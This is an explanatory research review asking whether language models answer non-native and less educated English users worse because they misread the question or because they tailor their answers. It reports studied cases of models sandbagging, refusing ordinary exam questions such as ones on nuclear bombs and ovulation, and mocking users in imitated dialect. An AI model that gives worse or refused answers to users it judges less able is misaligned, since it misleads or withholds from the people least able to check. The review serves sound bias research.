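# Misunderstanding or tailoring: why language models answer non-native English users less accurately

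## Why might a model answer non-native users less accurately?

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in a very large body of text, in which English from the United States is heavily represented. They then train the models further towards answers that human raters prefer. Many people who write to these chatbots in English learned it as a second language, and since 2024 several research groups have reported that such users get worse answers than native speakers do. Two early reports are *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) and *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024). The cause is much less clear, because quite different faults in a model can produce the same drop in accuracy.

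Take one question with a definite answer and put it in three ways:

1. "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level?"
2. "Why water in mountain is boiling in more low temperature than water of sea?"
3. "I am not a native speaker of English. Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level?"

The correct answer is that air pressure falls with height. Suppose a model gives that answer to version 1 but gets the other two wrong. It answers version 2 by saying that salt raises the boiling point of sea water, which is true, but the writer was asking about altitude and meant "at sea level" by "water of sea". It answers version 3 with the simple but wrong explanation that mountain air is colder. Version 3 repeats the question from version 1 word for word and adds only a line about who is asking, so the question's wording gives the model nothing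 new to misread.

An accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct answers between two groups of users, or between two versions of a prompt. The reply about salt is a comprehension failure, a worse answer that results from the model not understanding the question. The reply about cold air looks like tailoring, which happens when the model understands the question but changes its answer because of what it infers about the user or reads in a description of them. Such a description, whether one line or a short biography, is a stated profile. *Tailored to you* (2026) uses the term "second-order personalising" for tailoring based only on the model's own inferences.

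Tailoring becomes a problem when it changes the facts as well as the vocabulary. A reply to version 3 that only explained air pressure in shorter words would also be tailoring, and many learners would welcome it.

### Two paths from the wording to the answer

The wording of a question can affect the answer both by conveying what is being asked and by revealing something about the writer. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, for whom a football is brown, while "colour" suggests someone who expects a black and white ball.

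They draw the process as a causal graph with four parts. The model receives a text x, extracts a meaning s from it, and may also infer a background b, such as "speaks American English". The answer y depends on s and, if the model personalises, on b as well. A comprehension failure is a fault in the step from x to s, whereas tailoring leaves s intact and changes y through b. A stated profile supplies b directly, which makes it convenient for experimenters.

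Jin and colleagues define personalisation as a causal effect of background on the answer. It exists if there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)),

where do(·) means that someone sets the background and does not merely observe it. Since nobody can reliably find b inside a large model and set it by hand, they set it indirectly. They rewrite a question in the style of another group, try to keep the meaning the same, and compare the paired answers.

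Attributing different answers to personalisation is hard to fault when the two versions of a question differ only in "color" and "colour". For non-native English, it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the model understands both versions the same way. A rewritten question can mean the same thing to every human reader while the model interprets it differently. The answers then differ for reasons unrelated to the user's background, but the comparison still counts this as personalisation. Jin and colleagues concede that a rewriting may fail to preserve the meaning, but they consider this a fairly minor concern given how well current models rewrite. Even a rewriting that preserves the meaning for human readers cannot guarantee that the model being tested recovers it.

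### Two models with the same gap

Two hypothetical models, M and T, each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly in standard English but only 80 when the same questions are written in non-native English, an accuracy gap of ten points. Model M misreads ten of the questions in their non-native wording and does not adjust its answers to the writer. Model T reads all 100 correctly, but it uses grammatical errors to identify the writer as non-native and then gives simpler, false answers to ten questions.

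Nothing in the two scores separates M from T. Asking 10,000 questions would not help either, since a larger sample only measures the same ten points more precisely. The models come apart when the experimenter changes the wording and the profile separately. These are the scores one would expect, with invented numbers throughout:

| Prompt | Model M (misreads) | Model T (tailors) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording, no profile | 90% | 90% |
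| Non-native wording, no profile | 80% | 80% |
| Standard wording, profile says "non-native" | 90% | 80% |
| Non-native wording, profile says "native" | 80% | 90% |
| Non-native wording, corrected before answering | 90% | 90% |

A fixed-question test compares the first and third rows. It keeps the question's wording the same and changes only the stated profile, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from a misread question, although it can still come from the mere presence of extra text. A rewording test compares the first and second rows. It states nothing about the user and tries to keep the meaning the same while changing the wording. Either misunderstanding or tailoring could cause a drop in this test, so M and T look identical in it.

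The first four rows form most of a crossed design, which varies wording and stated identity independently so that the experimenter can estimate the effect of each. A full version would add the two cells where profile and wording agree. The 90% for Model T in the fourth row assumes that the model infers the user's identity from the profile rather than the grammar. A real model might well go by the grammar instead, in which case T would also score 80% in that row, the same as M, but the third row would still distinguish them.

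In a variation on this idea, Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, put the dialect in the instruction and leave the text the model must respond to unchanged. In one condition, a speaker of Singapore English asks for "one short sentence answer"; in another, a user writes in standard English and states that he is Singaporean. The user's dialect can then influence the reply with little risk of making the task unclear.

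The last row gives the correction baseline, which is accuracy when a person or another model rewrites a non-native prompt in standard English before the answering model sees it. A translation baseline instead translates a question from another language into English first. Both are meant to change the wording while keeping the intended question the same. Correction repairs the grammar but also removes the clue to the writer's identity, so it restores accuracy equally in M and T. As the table shows, a successful correction therefore doesn't prove misunderstanding. Separating M from T would require correcting the prompt and then telling the answering model that a non-native speaker wrote it.

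Real models may also do both. A model that misunderstands five questions and tailors its answers to five others has the same ten-point gap, so evidence for one mechanism doesn't rule out the other.

### Other explanations for a gap

Comprehension failure and tailoring do not exhaust the possibilities. At least five other things can lower a score or imitate one of them.

Sometimes a prompt lacks the information needed to answer the original question. If the writer of version 2 had left out "in mountain", no reader could have worked out that the question was about altitude. This is called information loss, and it happens when a rewording removes or alters something needed to answer, so that the original question can't be recovered. It would be unfair to blame the model for this. The risk grows when researchers produce non-native English artificially. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in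 Translation*, divide fluency into content, organisation, vocabulary, language use and mechanics, and have a model write prompts at four levels of each. Vocabulary, language use and mechanics mostly concern how a person phrases a request, while content concerns how much of the request is present. The instructions for the lowest content level specify ideas that are vague, off-topic or too thin to evaluate, and a prompt like that deserves a worse answer whoever sends it. Zhou and colleagues therefore have people rate how well the rewritten prompts preserve the original meaning, and any rewording test needs a similar check.

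Prompts written by real people can lose information too. Reusens and colleagues asked participants to fill in a missing part of a task, and discarded the attempts that went wrong. One participant was shown a multiple-choice question about why "He is wearing a green car" makes no sense, but wrote an instruction to rate the sentence A or B. A model could not have recovered the original question from that instruction, however well it understood English.

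Version 3 is also longer than version 1, so perhaps any irrelevant sentence would have disturbed the answer, and the user's first language played no part. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of distraction as a failure of ability rather than knowledge, because the model answers correctly once the irrelevant text is removed. But Model T, which tailors its answers, also recovers when the profile is removed, so this test can't distinguish distraction from tailoring. A neutral-text control can distinguish them by replacing the profile with a passage of similar length that says nothing about the user. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses strings of made-up words for this purpose.

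Their method also shows that the accuracy gap can understate how many answers changed. For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtract accuracy without the added text from accuracy with it. The average of these differences is the change in overall accuracy, and the average of their absolute values is what they call instability. If an added passage turns 15 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, overall accuracy falls by ten points, but 20 answers have changed. A profile that only made the model's answers more erratic could produce that pattern. Answers also vary between runs of the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how much instability chance alone would create and subtract it.

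Scoring rules can also create a gap if they count refusals against accuracy. If a model declines ten more questions in every hundred from non-native users and answers the rest as before, its accuracy falls by up to ten points, even though it makes no more false statements. Poole-Dayan and colleagues record replies as correct, incorrect or refused, so readers can distinguish refusals from wrong answers. A refusal can still be tailoring if the user's profile prompted it. But it harms users differently from a false answer, because a user who gets no answer knows it and can look elsewhere.

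Some replies also contain the right answer in a form the scoring program cannot use. The model may reply in Spanish because it has inferred that the user speaks Spanish, repeat the instructions, or discuss two options at length when the task required one letter. Reusens and colleagues describe all of these, and their scoring counts a reply as wrong when it mentions both options. Switching language in response to a profile is certainly tailoring, but the answer itself may still be correct, and someone has to read the failed replies to find out.

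Imitation is the hardest of these explanations to classify. A model trained to predict the next word has learned what kind of text tends to follow what. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that buggy programs in the training data probably precede more buggy programs, so a model may continue a flawed program with further flaws even when it could do better. The paper calls this "unwanted imitation". A question in halting English might likewise draw a reply in the same style, and perhaps at the same level of knowledge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a reply that begins "speaks in simple, broken English". Accuracy need not suffer if only the style changes. If the level of knowledge drops too, the result may look just like tailoring, although imitation does not obviously require any inference about the writer. A change in the reply's style alongside the lost accuracy would probably be only a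 hint of imitation.

*Inverse Scaling* takes its example from work on Codex, an early code-writing model. The original Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), had already considered whether buggy input confuses the model so that it can't write good code afterwards. It concludes that this is unlikely to matter much, because the training data contains plenty of bad code. Something similar may be true of non-native English, which is fairly common on the internet. This argument seems more persuasive for the small slips of a writer at level C, the proficient end of the European CEFR scale, than for the sentences of a beginner at level A.

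### Why the cause matters

If the main problem is comprehension, the remedy is to improve the model's understanding by training it on more varied English, correcting the question's English before answering, or having the model ask what the user meant. None of these would help much if the model understands the question but tailors its answer to a non-native user.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest how training could lead a model to tailor its answers this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer a false answer that confirms what they already believe. Training could therefore teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated, and to non-native speakers if the model reproduces a negative stereotype of them. Lower accuracy alone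 does not confirm this hypothesis.

This behaviour is called sandbagging, which generally means performing below one's ability. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) explains that in the early studies of user profiles, it means giving less accurate answers to users who seem less able to check them. Showing that a model tailors its answers deliberately, rather than just that it tailors them, takes separate evidence that the model had the correct answer available and gave a worse one in a way that served some end, such as approval.

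The two faults also differ in how easily a user can catch them. Someone who asked about mountains and got a paragraph about salt has a fair chance of noticing, and can ask again. The reply about cold air is harder to catch because it fits the question and sounds reasonable, and the people most likely to accept it are those who did not know the answer and cannot easily check it.

A user can run a prompt through a grammar checker and remove much of what a model might misread, but this doesn't change a profile the system already holds. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user across conversations. If models do tailor their answers to the user, a stored note that someone is still learning English could keep lowering the accuracy of the answers even after that person's questions no longer contain errors.

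## Does accuracy fall when only the description of the user changes?

If a model's only fault were misreading questions in non-native English, adding a biography of the user to the same questions would not change its score. However, a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean the model is tailoring its answers, because it reads the biography and the question as one continuous text. A mention of fishing might distract it from a question about bar charts, and the biography may be in a different style of English from the question.

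For a few questions, the biography may also change what counts as a good answer. TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions built around common misconceptions, includes "How were the sun and the stars created?" Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether a model should adapt to the user's beliefs on subjects like that. Giving different users different answers is much harder to defend on science exam questions.

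### The 2022 experiment and its missing baseline

Most later work on stated user profiles goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues. They generated biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users and gave them to a model with TruthfulQA questions. The model's answers were less accurate for the "very uneducated" users, according to the survey *AI Deception* (2023).

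The comparison shows that the two biographies had different effects, but not which one changed the model's accuracy. Suppose a model scores 70% after the educated biography and 60% after the uneducated one. If it scores 70% with no biography, the uneducated biography lowered its accuracy. If it scores 60%, the uneducated biography had no effect and the educated one raised accuracy, perhaps by making the whole prompt look like an exchange between experts. As Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out, Perez and colleagues did not report the score without a biography. They also tested only on TruthfulQA and used models that were not publicly available.

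TruthfulQA's wrong answers are things that many people believe, so a model could lose accuracy there by agreeing with misconceptions it expects an uneducated user to hold, while still getting ordinary facts right for everyone. Also, neither biography was about the user's English.

### GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3

To fill these gaps, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on all 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each prompt consisted of a biography followed by a multiple-choice question, and the baseline was the question alone. In a short system prompt, they told the model to pick one of the answer choices, but they deliberately gave no instruction about whether to take the biography into account.

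The main experiment used four user biographies. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is weak. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and Alexei, from a Russian village, both had little schooling, and Alexei is also a non-native speaker. On TruthfulQA, all three models (GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3) scored significantly below their baselines for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers (p < 0.05). The results on SciQ were weaker. Claude was less accurate for both less educated users (p < 0.01). Llama 3 and Claude were less accurate for the non-native speakers, but only at p < 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. GPT-4's small losses for the less educated users were not significant.

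These tests compare each user with the baseline rather than with the other users, so the result for English proficiency is hard to interpret. Claude did worse on TruthfulQA for every user than for the baseline, including Dr. Williams, a native speaker with a Harvard doctorate. Its lower accuracy for Dr. Patel is therefore weak evidence that her English had an effect. Comparing Patel with Williams would better isolate that effect, but they also differ in country and field.

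TruthfulQA has 437 "adversarial" questions, which target misconceptions that models are prone to repeat, and 380 others. GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost accuracy significantly for less educated users only on the adversarial questions. This is roughly what I would expect if the models were agreeing with beliefs they attributed to the user, although a distracted model might also fall back on popular errors. GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern for Dr. Patel, losing accuracy significantly only on the non-adversarial questions. Claude showed no clear difference between the two sets. A loss that is significant on only one set doesn't establish that the sets differ, so I would not draw strong conclusions from this split.

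### What changes when only schooling, country or name changes

To isolate education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies with identical hobbies and very similar language, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and question set | No biography | US, educated | US, less educated | Iran, educated | Iran, less educated |
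|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

The table shows no significant effect for GPT-4. Claude's accuracy on SciQ is more than 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one, while the difference between the two Americans is 2.4 points. Because the biographies in each pair are so similar, extra text is unlikely to explain the Iranian result.

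Llama 3 clearly reacts to the biographies, but its results don't fit the description "less accurate answers for vulnerable users". On SciQ, every biography lowered its accuracy by between 12 and 23 points, and the educated American's lowered it more than the less educated American's. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy rose with the biographies, most of all with the less educated Iranian's.

A further experiment varied the country. For educated users, the researchers adapted real biographies of doctoral students. For less educated users they could find no suitable originals, so they had GPT-4 adapt a biography to each country and edited the names by hand. Each biography came in two versions, one with a male name and one with a female name. The SciQ scores, averaged over the two names, were:

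| SciQ accuracy (%) | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| Educated, US | 95.9 | 89.7 | 95.1 |
| Educated, Iran | 96.3 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
| Educated, China | 96.0 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| Less educated, US | 93.9 | 75.4 | 92.0 |
| Less educated, Iran | 93.4 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Less educated, China | 94.0 | 73.9 | 83.8 |

Among educated users, country made essentially no difference to GPT-4's or Llama 3's accuracy. Their only score significantly below the baseline on either question set was Llama 3's on TruthfulQA for the American woman, and only at p < 0.1. The experiment made 36 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce three or four results at that threshold. Claude did worse for the educated Iranians on both sets. But on TruthfulQA it scored 82.2% and 81.0% for the two Chinese users, above its baseline of 78.2%, which is hard to reconcile with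 lower accuracy for foreigners in general.

All three models lost accuracy on SciQ for the less educated users, and for GPT-4 and Llama 3 the loss was about as large for Americans as for anyone else. But the biographies differed in source as well as education, since the educated ones came from real students and the less educated ones from GPT-4. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found no systematic difference between real and synthetic biographies. Still, Llama 3 scored about 90% for the educated Americans here and 67% for the educated American in the matched pairs. Such a large gap between two descriptions of the same kind of user suggests that, for Llama 3 at least, something in the text mattered more than the trait it was meant to represent.

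The study's cleanest comparison tests the effect of gender rather than language, by changing only the name in the user's biography and keeping its length, style and content the same. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on TruthfulQA was still about two points lower for educated women than for educated men (p < 0.005). The study used only one male and one female name per country, so the effect may be specific to those names. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a detail about the user can change how often the model answers correctly, even when it hasn't misread the question and the prompt contains no extra text.

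### How much of the gap is refusals?

GPT-4 refused 0.19% of questions with no biography and 0.03% when the biography described a less educated foreign user. For Llama 3, the rates were 1.95% and 1.83%. Since neither model refused more often with the biography, any accuracy they lost came from wrong answers.

Claude refused 3.61% of questions when given no user biography and 10.9% when the biography described a less educated foreign user. It refused 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for educated foreigners, so neither low education nor foreign origin alone raised the rate much.

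Poole-Dayan and colleagues pool the refusals over both question sets, so an exact recalculation is impossible. An approximate one averages the accuracy scores in the matched-pair and country experiments, giving the two question sets equal weight, and combines them with the pooled refusal rates. For Claude it gives:

| User | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
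| No biography | 86.9 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 90.1 |
| US, educated | 86.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 89.7 |
| Foreign, educated | 85.9 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 89.2 |
| US, less educated | 83.1 | 3.0 | 13.8 | 85.7 |
| Foreign, less educated | 75.7 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 84.9 |

Accuracy falls by about 11 points for users described as less educated foreigners, but by only about 5 points on the questions Claude answered. Wrong answers are about as common for less educated Americans as for less educated foreigners. On these figures, low education is associated with about four more wrong answers per hundred questions, and also being foreign is associated with about eight more refusals.

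The bottom row is the least certain because the refusal rates also cover the four main biographies, whose accuracy the researchers published only as a bar chart. Claude may have refused Alexei's questions unusually often. If it refused 30% of them, the average refusal rate for the other five less educated foreigners would be about 7%, and their share of wrong answers would be nearer 17%. More than three-quarters of the gap would then remain among answered questions. Either way, wrong answers account for some of the drop in accuracy.

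The refusals seem to have been concentrated in certain subjects. Claude declined to discuss nuclear power, reproductive anatomy, weapons and the 9/11 attacks, among other things, with less educated users from Iran or Russia. Several of these subjects come up in science exams, which may be why Claude's accuracy on SciQ was 12 points lower for less educated Iranians than for less educated Americans, but only about one point lower on TruthfulQA.

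One SciQ question asks which type of bomb releases a much larger fraction of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. With no biography, Claude answered "nuclear" and explained why. When the biography described a Russian villager, Claude said it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. The question was identical and Claude could evidently answer it, so this is a strong example of tailoring. It is harder to say whether the tailoring was deliberate, since a safety rule triggered by "bomb" and "Russia" appearing together would have the same result.

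Other refusals have less to do with safety. When given an exam question about which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude objected that it was unrelated to the user's interest in fishing and old cars. Claude seems to have treated the user's biography as the topic of the conversation and the question as a digression. In another reply, it declined to answer because the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in his small village, and said it did not want to "guess and possibly mislead" him. This second refusal is much closer to a judgement about what the user ought to hear.

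### The biographies are in broken English too

The appendix to the preprint by Poole-Dayan and colleagues prints the four main biographies. The two non-native speakers mention that their English is poor, and their biographies are also written in poor English. Dr. Patel writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?" and Alexei writes "book learning not my strong". The researchers had asked GPT-4 for a first-person biography of someone who "speaks poor English", and GPT-4 wrote it that way. Jimmy, the less educated native speaker, writes in a heavy Texan dialect.

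The style of the prompt varied, but the question was always in standard English, so the experiment rules out misreading of the question. It doesn't show whether the models reacted to being told that the user is a non-native speaker or to a paragraph of non-native writing.

Separating the effect of Dr. Patel's mistakes from the effect of her saying she is still learning English would take two more versions of her biography, one that says so in flawless English and one that makes the same mistakes without commenting on them. None of the printed biographies does either. The closest is that of Farhad Rezaei, an Iranian doctoral student, which is in nearly standard English with a slip or two such as "an PhD student". GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost no significant accuracy for educated Iranians like him. Foreign origin may therefore have little effect on these models' accuracy without broken English, but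 Rezaei also studies computational linguistics and doesn't say he finds English difficult, and either could explain the result.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the generated biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. A real learner of English is unlikely to tell a chatbot about his village, his fishing and his folk music before asking about the water cycle, as Alexei does.

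### Replies in the user's own voice

Some of Claude's replies imitated the user's English. When asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, it began, "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and classed 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users as condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users and for the other two models.

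A mocking reply can still be accurate, in which case it would not lower the accuracy score. In one of the printed examples, Claude correctly tells Alexei that "bar graph is right answer". In another, it says in mock dialect that Greek and Roman statues were originally painted in vibrant colours, which is also true.

They do raise the possibility that Claude was imitating the user rather than adjusting its answer for him. *AI Deception* also offers imitation as an explanation for sandbagging. More recent evidence suggests that the imitation is selective. Zhou and colleagues tested 34 open-weight models and found that replies mirrored a prompt's vocabulary and rhetoric but not its misspellings. Claude's "tink" is odd in this respect because no printed biography contains that spelling, so Claude seems to have supplied a stock accent of its own.

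Some replies go further and speak as the user. Claude answered a question about investing to beat inflation by writing that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". It answered one about the amniotic egg by saying that "this ol' boy's expertise" lay more in car repair and whittling wood, which are Jimmy's hobbies. A model that plays Jimmy will answer a biology question about as well as it predicts Jimmy would. Its score drops because it has mistaken the user's biography for its own, which can happen without any judgment about what Jimmy should be told.

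The set-up made this confusion likely because the biography is in the first person, comes directly before the question, and is not labelled as describing someone else. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) avoids the problem by putting the user's identity in the system prompt and then checking, with questions about the user, that the model does not mistake that identity for its own. Without such a check, it is impossible to tell how many of Claude's errors came from playing a character. The quoted replies show that this happened, but they are a small selection, and most of Claude's errors for less educated Americans and Iranians may have been ordinary-looking wrong choices.

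### Newer models

The AAAI version of the study appeared in 2026 but covers the same three models from early 2024, whose developers have released several generations since. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* reports failed attempts to reproduce the effect of stated education. Studies of somewhat newer models show that user profiles can still change answers, though they mostly address a different question.

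Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash 514 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, under the profiles of ten simulated users. Gemini scored lower with every profile than in any of its ten runs without one. For 22% of the questions, at least one profile led Gemini to an answer it had not given in those ten runs, compared with 13% for GPT-4o mini. Some of these new answers would probably have appeared in another ten runs without profiles, so the percentages overstate the effect of the profiles, but the consistent drop in Gemini's score is harder to attribute to chance. Wang and colleagues do not compare users by education or English proficiency, so their result could equally reflect a general loss of accuracy from added personal text or tailoring to particular groups.

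*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on emotional reasoning with different user profiles in memory. Performance changed significantly in 11, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models did better for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers. This comparison is closer to the one between Dr. Williams and Alexei, and because both groups have profiles, the difference is harder to attribute to extra text. But the profiles describe social advantage, not language, and judging emotions is very different from answering science exam questions.

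Haq and Saldías (2026) stated the user's identity in standard English, which avoids the problem of broken English in the biography. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B refused more often when told that the user was Black. The study covers race and nationality and measures how closely each reply resembles a reference text from Wikipedia, so it doesn't show whether either model would give a wrong answer to someone who mentions, in standard English, that English is not their first language.

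## Do the effects of a stated profile replicate, and are they about the user?

In June 2024, Laurène Vaugrante, Mathias Niepert and Thilo Hagendorff tried to replicate the effect of a user's education and found almost none. They gave six models 750 reasoning tasks under three conditions: no biography, the biography of a highly educated user, and the biography of a poorly educated user. As they report in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, average accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, and neither fall was statistically significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.27). Accuracy was 0.1% higher for the poorly educated user than for the highly educated one.

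The six models included Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, both of which had lost accuracy in the experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different result. Differences in the questions, the biographies and the size of the experiment are more likely explanations.

### Different questions, different users

A conceptual replication tests the same idea as an earlier study with different materials. Vaugrante and colleagues replaced TruthfulQA with 150 tasks from each of five sets, covering common sense, multi-step inference, arithmetic, school science and short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They picked the tasks by hand because many in the published sets are faulty; in one set, 10.9% of the questions had punctuation errors.

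Models often repeat TruthfulQA's misconceptions even without a biography. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Reasoning tasks mostly don't involve popular misconceptions. For example, one question asks in which state, the first alphabetically, a lot of people play the fiddle, and offers Alabama, Alaska, Tennessee, "orchestra" and "violin case". It is hard to think of a popular false belief that would lead a model to a wrong answer there. The null result is therefore weak evidence on whether models repeat misconceptions to uneducated users, but it does count against the broader idea that they do worse for anyone who seems unable to check the answer.

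The printed biographies describe two Americans. Dr. Linda Johnson is a molecular biologist from Austin, and Leroy Jackson from Memphis left school after third grade and likes barbecue and blues. A small or absent effect for Leroy Jackson is compatible with the SciQ results from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which Claude lost far less accuracy for the less educated American than for the less educated Iranian. Neither biography describes a learner of English, so the experiment does not directly test the effect on non-native speakers.

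The results for Llama 3 8B are harder to reconcile. Its accuracy on SciQ had fallen 14 points with the less educated American profile. If Vaugrante and colleagues had found as large a fall, the other five models would have had to gain almost 2 points each to produce an average fall of 1%. One possible reason for the difference is that they let the models reason before giving a final answer.

The biographies clearly affected the models' replies. In one reply, Llama 3 8B took the user's biography for its own, beginning with "Shucks! I reckon I can give it a try!" and introducing itself as a simple fella from Memphis. It then correctly answered Alabama, and its accuracy did not fall.

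### How small an effect would the experiment miss?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size when that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When two conditions use separate samples of questions, the smallest accuracy gap that a test can detect with 80% power is roughly

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of answers in each condition. The 2.8 combines the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (1.96) with the 80% power (0.84). Assuming 85% accuracy, this gives:

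| Comparison | Answers per condition | Smallest gap with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one set of tasks | 150 | about 12 points |
| One model, all five sets | 750 | about 5 points |
| Six models pooled | 4,500 | about 2 points |

If a single model scored 3 points lower for poorly educated users, this experiment would detect the drop only about one time in three. Detecting a 2-point drop in one model with 80% power would take about 5,000 questions.

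The pooled result is more informative. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two biographies is roughly 1.5 points either side of zero, so a large average effect of education across the models is unlikely. But the average could hide a large effect on one model. If one of the six lost 6 points and the others lost nothing, the pooled loss would be 1 point, which the pooled test would detect about a quarter of the time. A test of the affected model alone would detect its 6-point loss more than 80% of the time.

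Vaugrante and colleagues used an unpaired chi-square test, as though each condition had different questions. In fact every condition used the same 750, so each question can serve as its own control. A paired test uses only the questions whose result changes. If a biography turns b answers from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, McNemar's test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level.

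Suppose a model answers 638 of 750 questions correctly without a biography. Adding one turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, which leaves 618 correct. An unpaired comparison of 638 with 618 gives χ² ≈ 2.0 (p = 0.16), while McNemar's test, which pairs the answers by question, gives χ² = 20²/40 = 10 (p = 0.002). Pairing helps here because few answers changed. In the formula for d, it replaces 2p(1 − p), about 25% here, with the share of questions whose result changes. If that share is 5%, 750 questions are enough to detect a gap of about 2.3 points in one model.

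Pairing might make the 1% fall in accuracy significant. If 6% of the pooled answers had changed between right and wrong, McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.006. But accuracy fell by about the same amount for both biographies, so a significant result would suggest that any biography lowers accuracy a little, whatever the user's education.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran their main experiment four times and used chi-square tests. Counting every run separately would turn the 817 TruthfulQA questions into 3,268 observations. But a model that gets a question wrong once will usually get it wrong again, so the later runs add much less information than new questions would. If all four runs gave identical answers, counting them separately would multiply χ² by four. A nonsignificant value of 1.5 (p = 0.22) would become a significant 6 (p = 0.01).

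Averaging the runs for each question and then comparing the averages in pairs is safer. Ignoring the pairs usually makes p-values too large, while counting repeats as independent makes them too small. Without the answers to individual questions, it is hard to tell which error matters more in the results from Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Pooling six models causes a milder version of the second error, because the 4,500 answers come from only 750 questions.

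### Profiles that do not fit the question

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, used McNemar's test and found much larger effects. They put a one-sentence profile of the user before questions from five factual sets:

- TriviaQA, which contains general trivia
- SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions that models often get wrong
- PubMedQA, which asks biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe
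- GPQA, which contains advanced multiple-choice questions in science
- TabFact, which asks whether statements about a table are true

They removed questions whose answers might depend on opinion. For each remaining question, they had the model under test write a profile of someone likely to ask it, and they drew an unrelated profile at random from a public collection. For a question about where the scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the on-topic user is a doctoral student researching the history of biological rhythms, and the unrelated one is an aspiring shipbroker. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the sets:

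| Model | PubMedQA, no profile | PubMedQA, on-topic | PubMedQA, unrelated | TriviaQA, no profile | TriviaQA, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 87.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
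| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

All six models were significantly less accurate on PubMedQA when given an unrelated profile. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 18.1%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among yes, no and maybe, so many of its replies must have contained no usable answer. It was also the only model with a significant loss on TriviaQA, and no model had one on GPQA.

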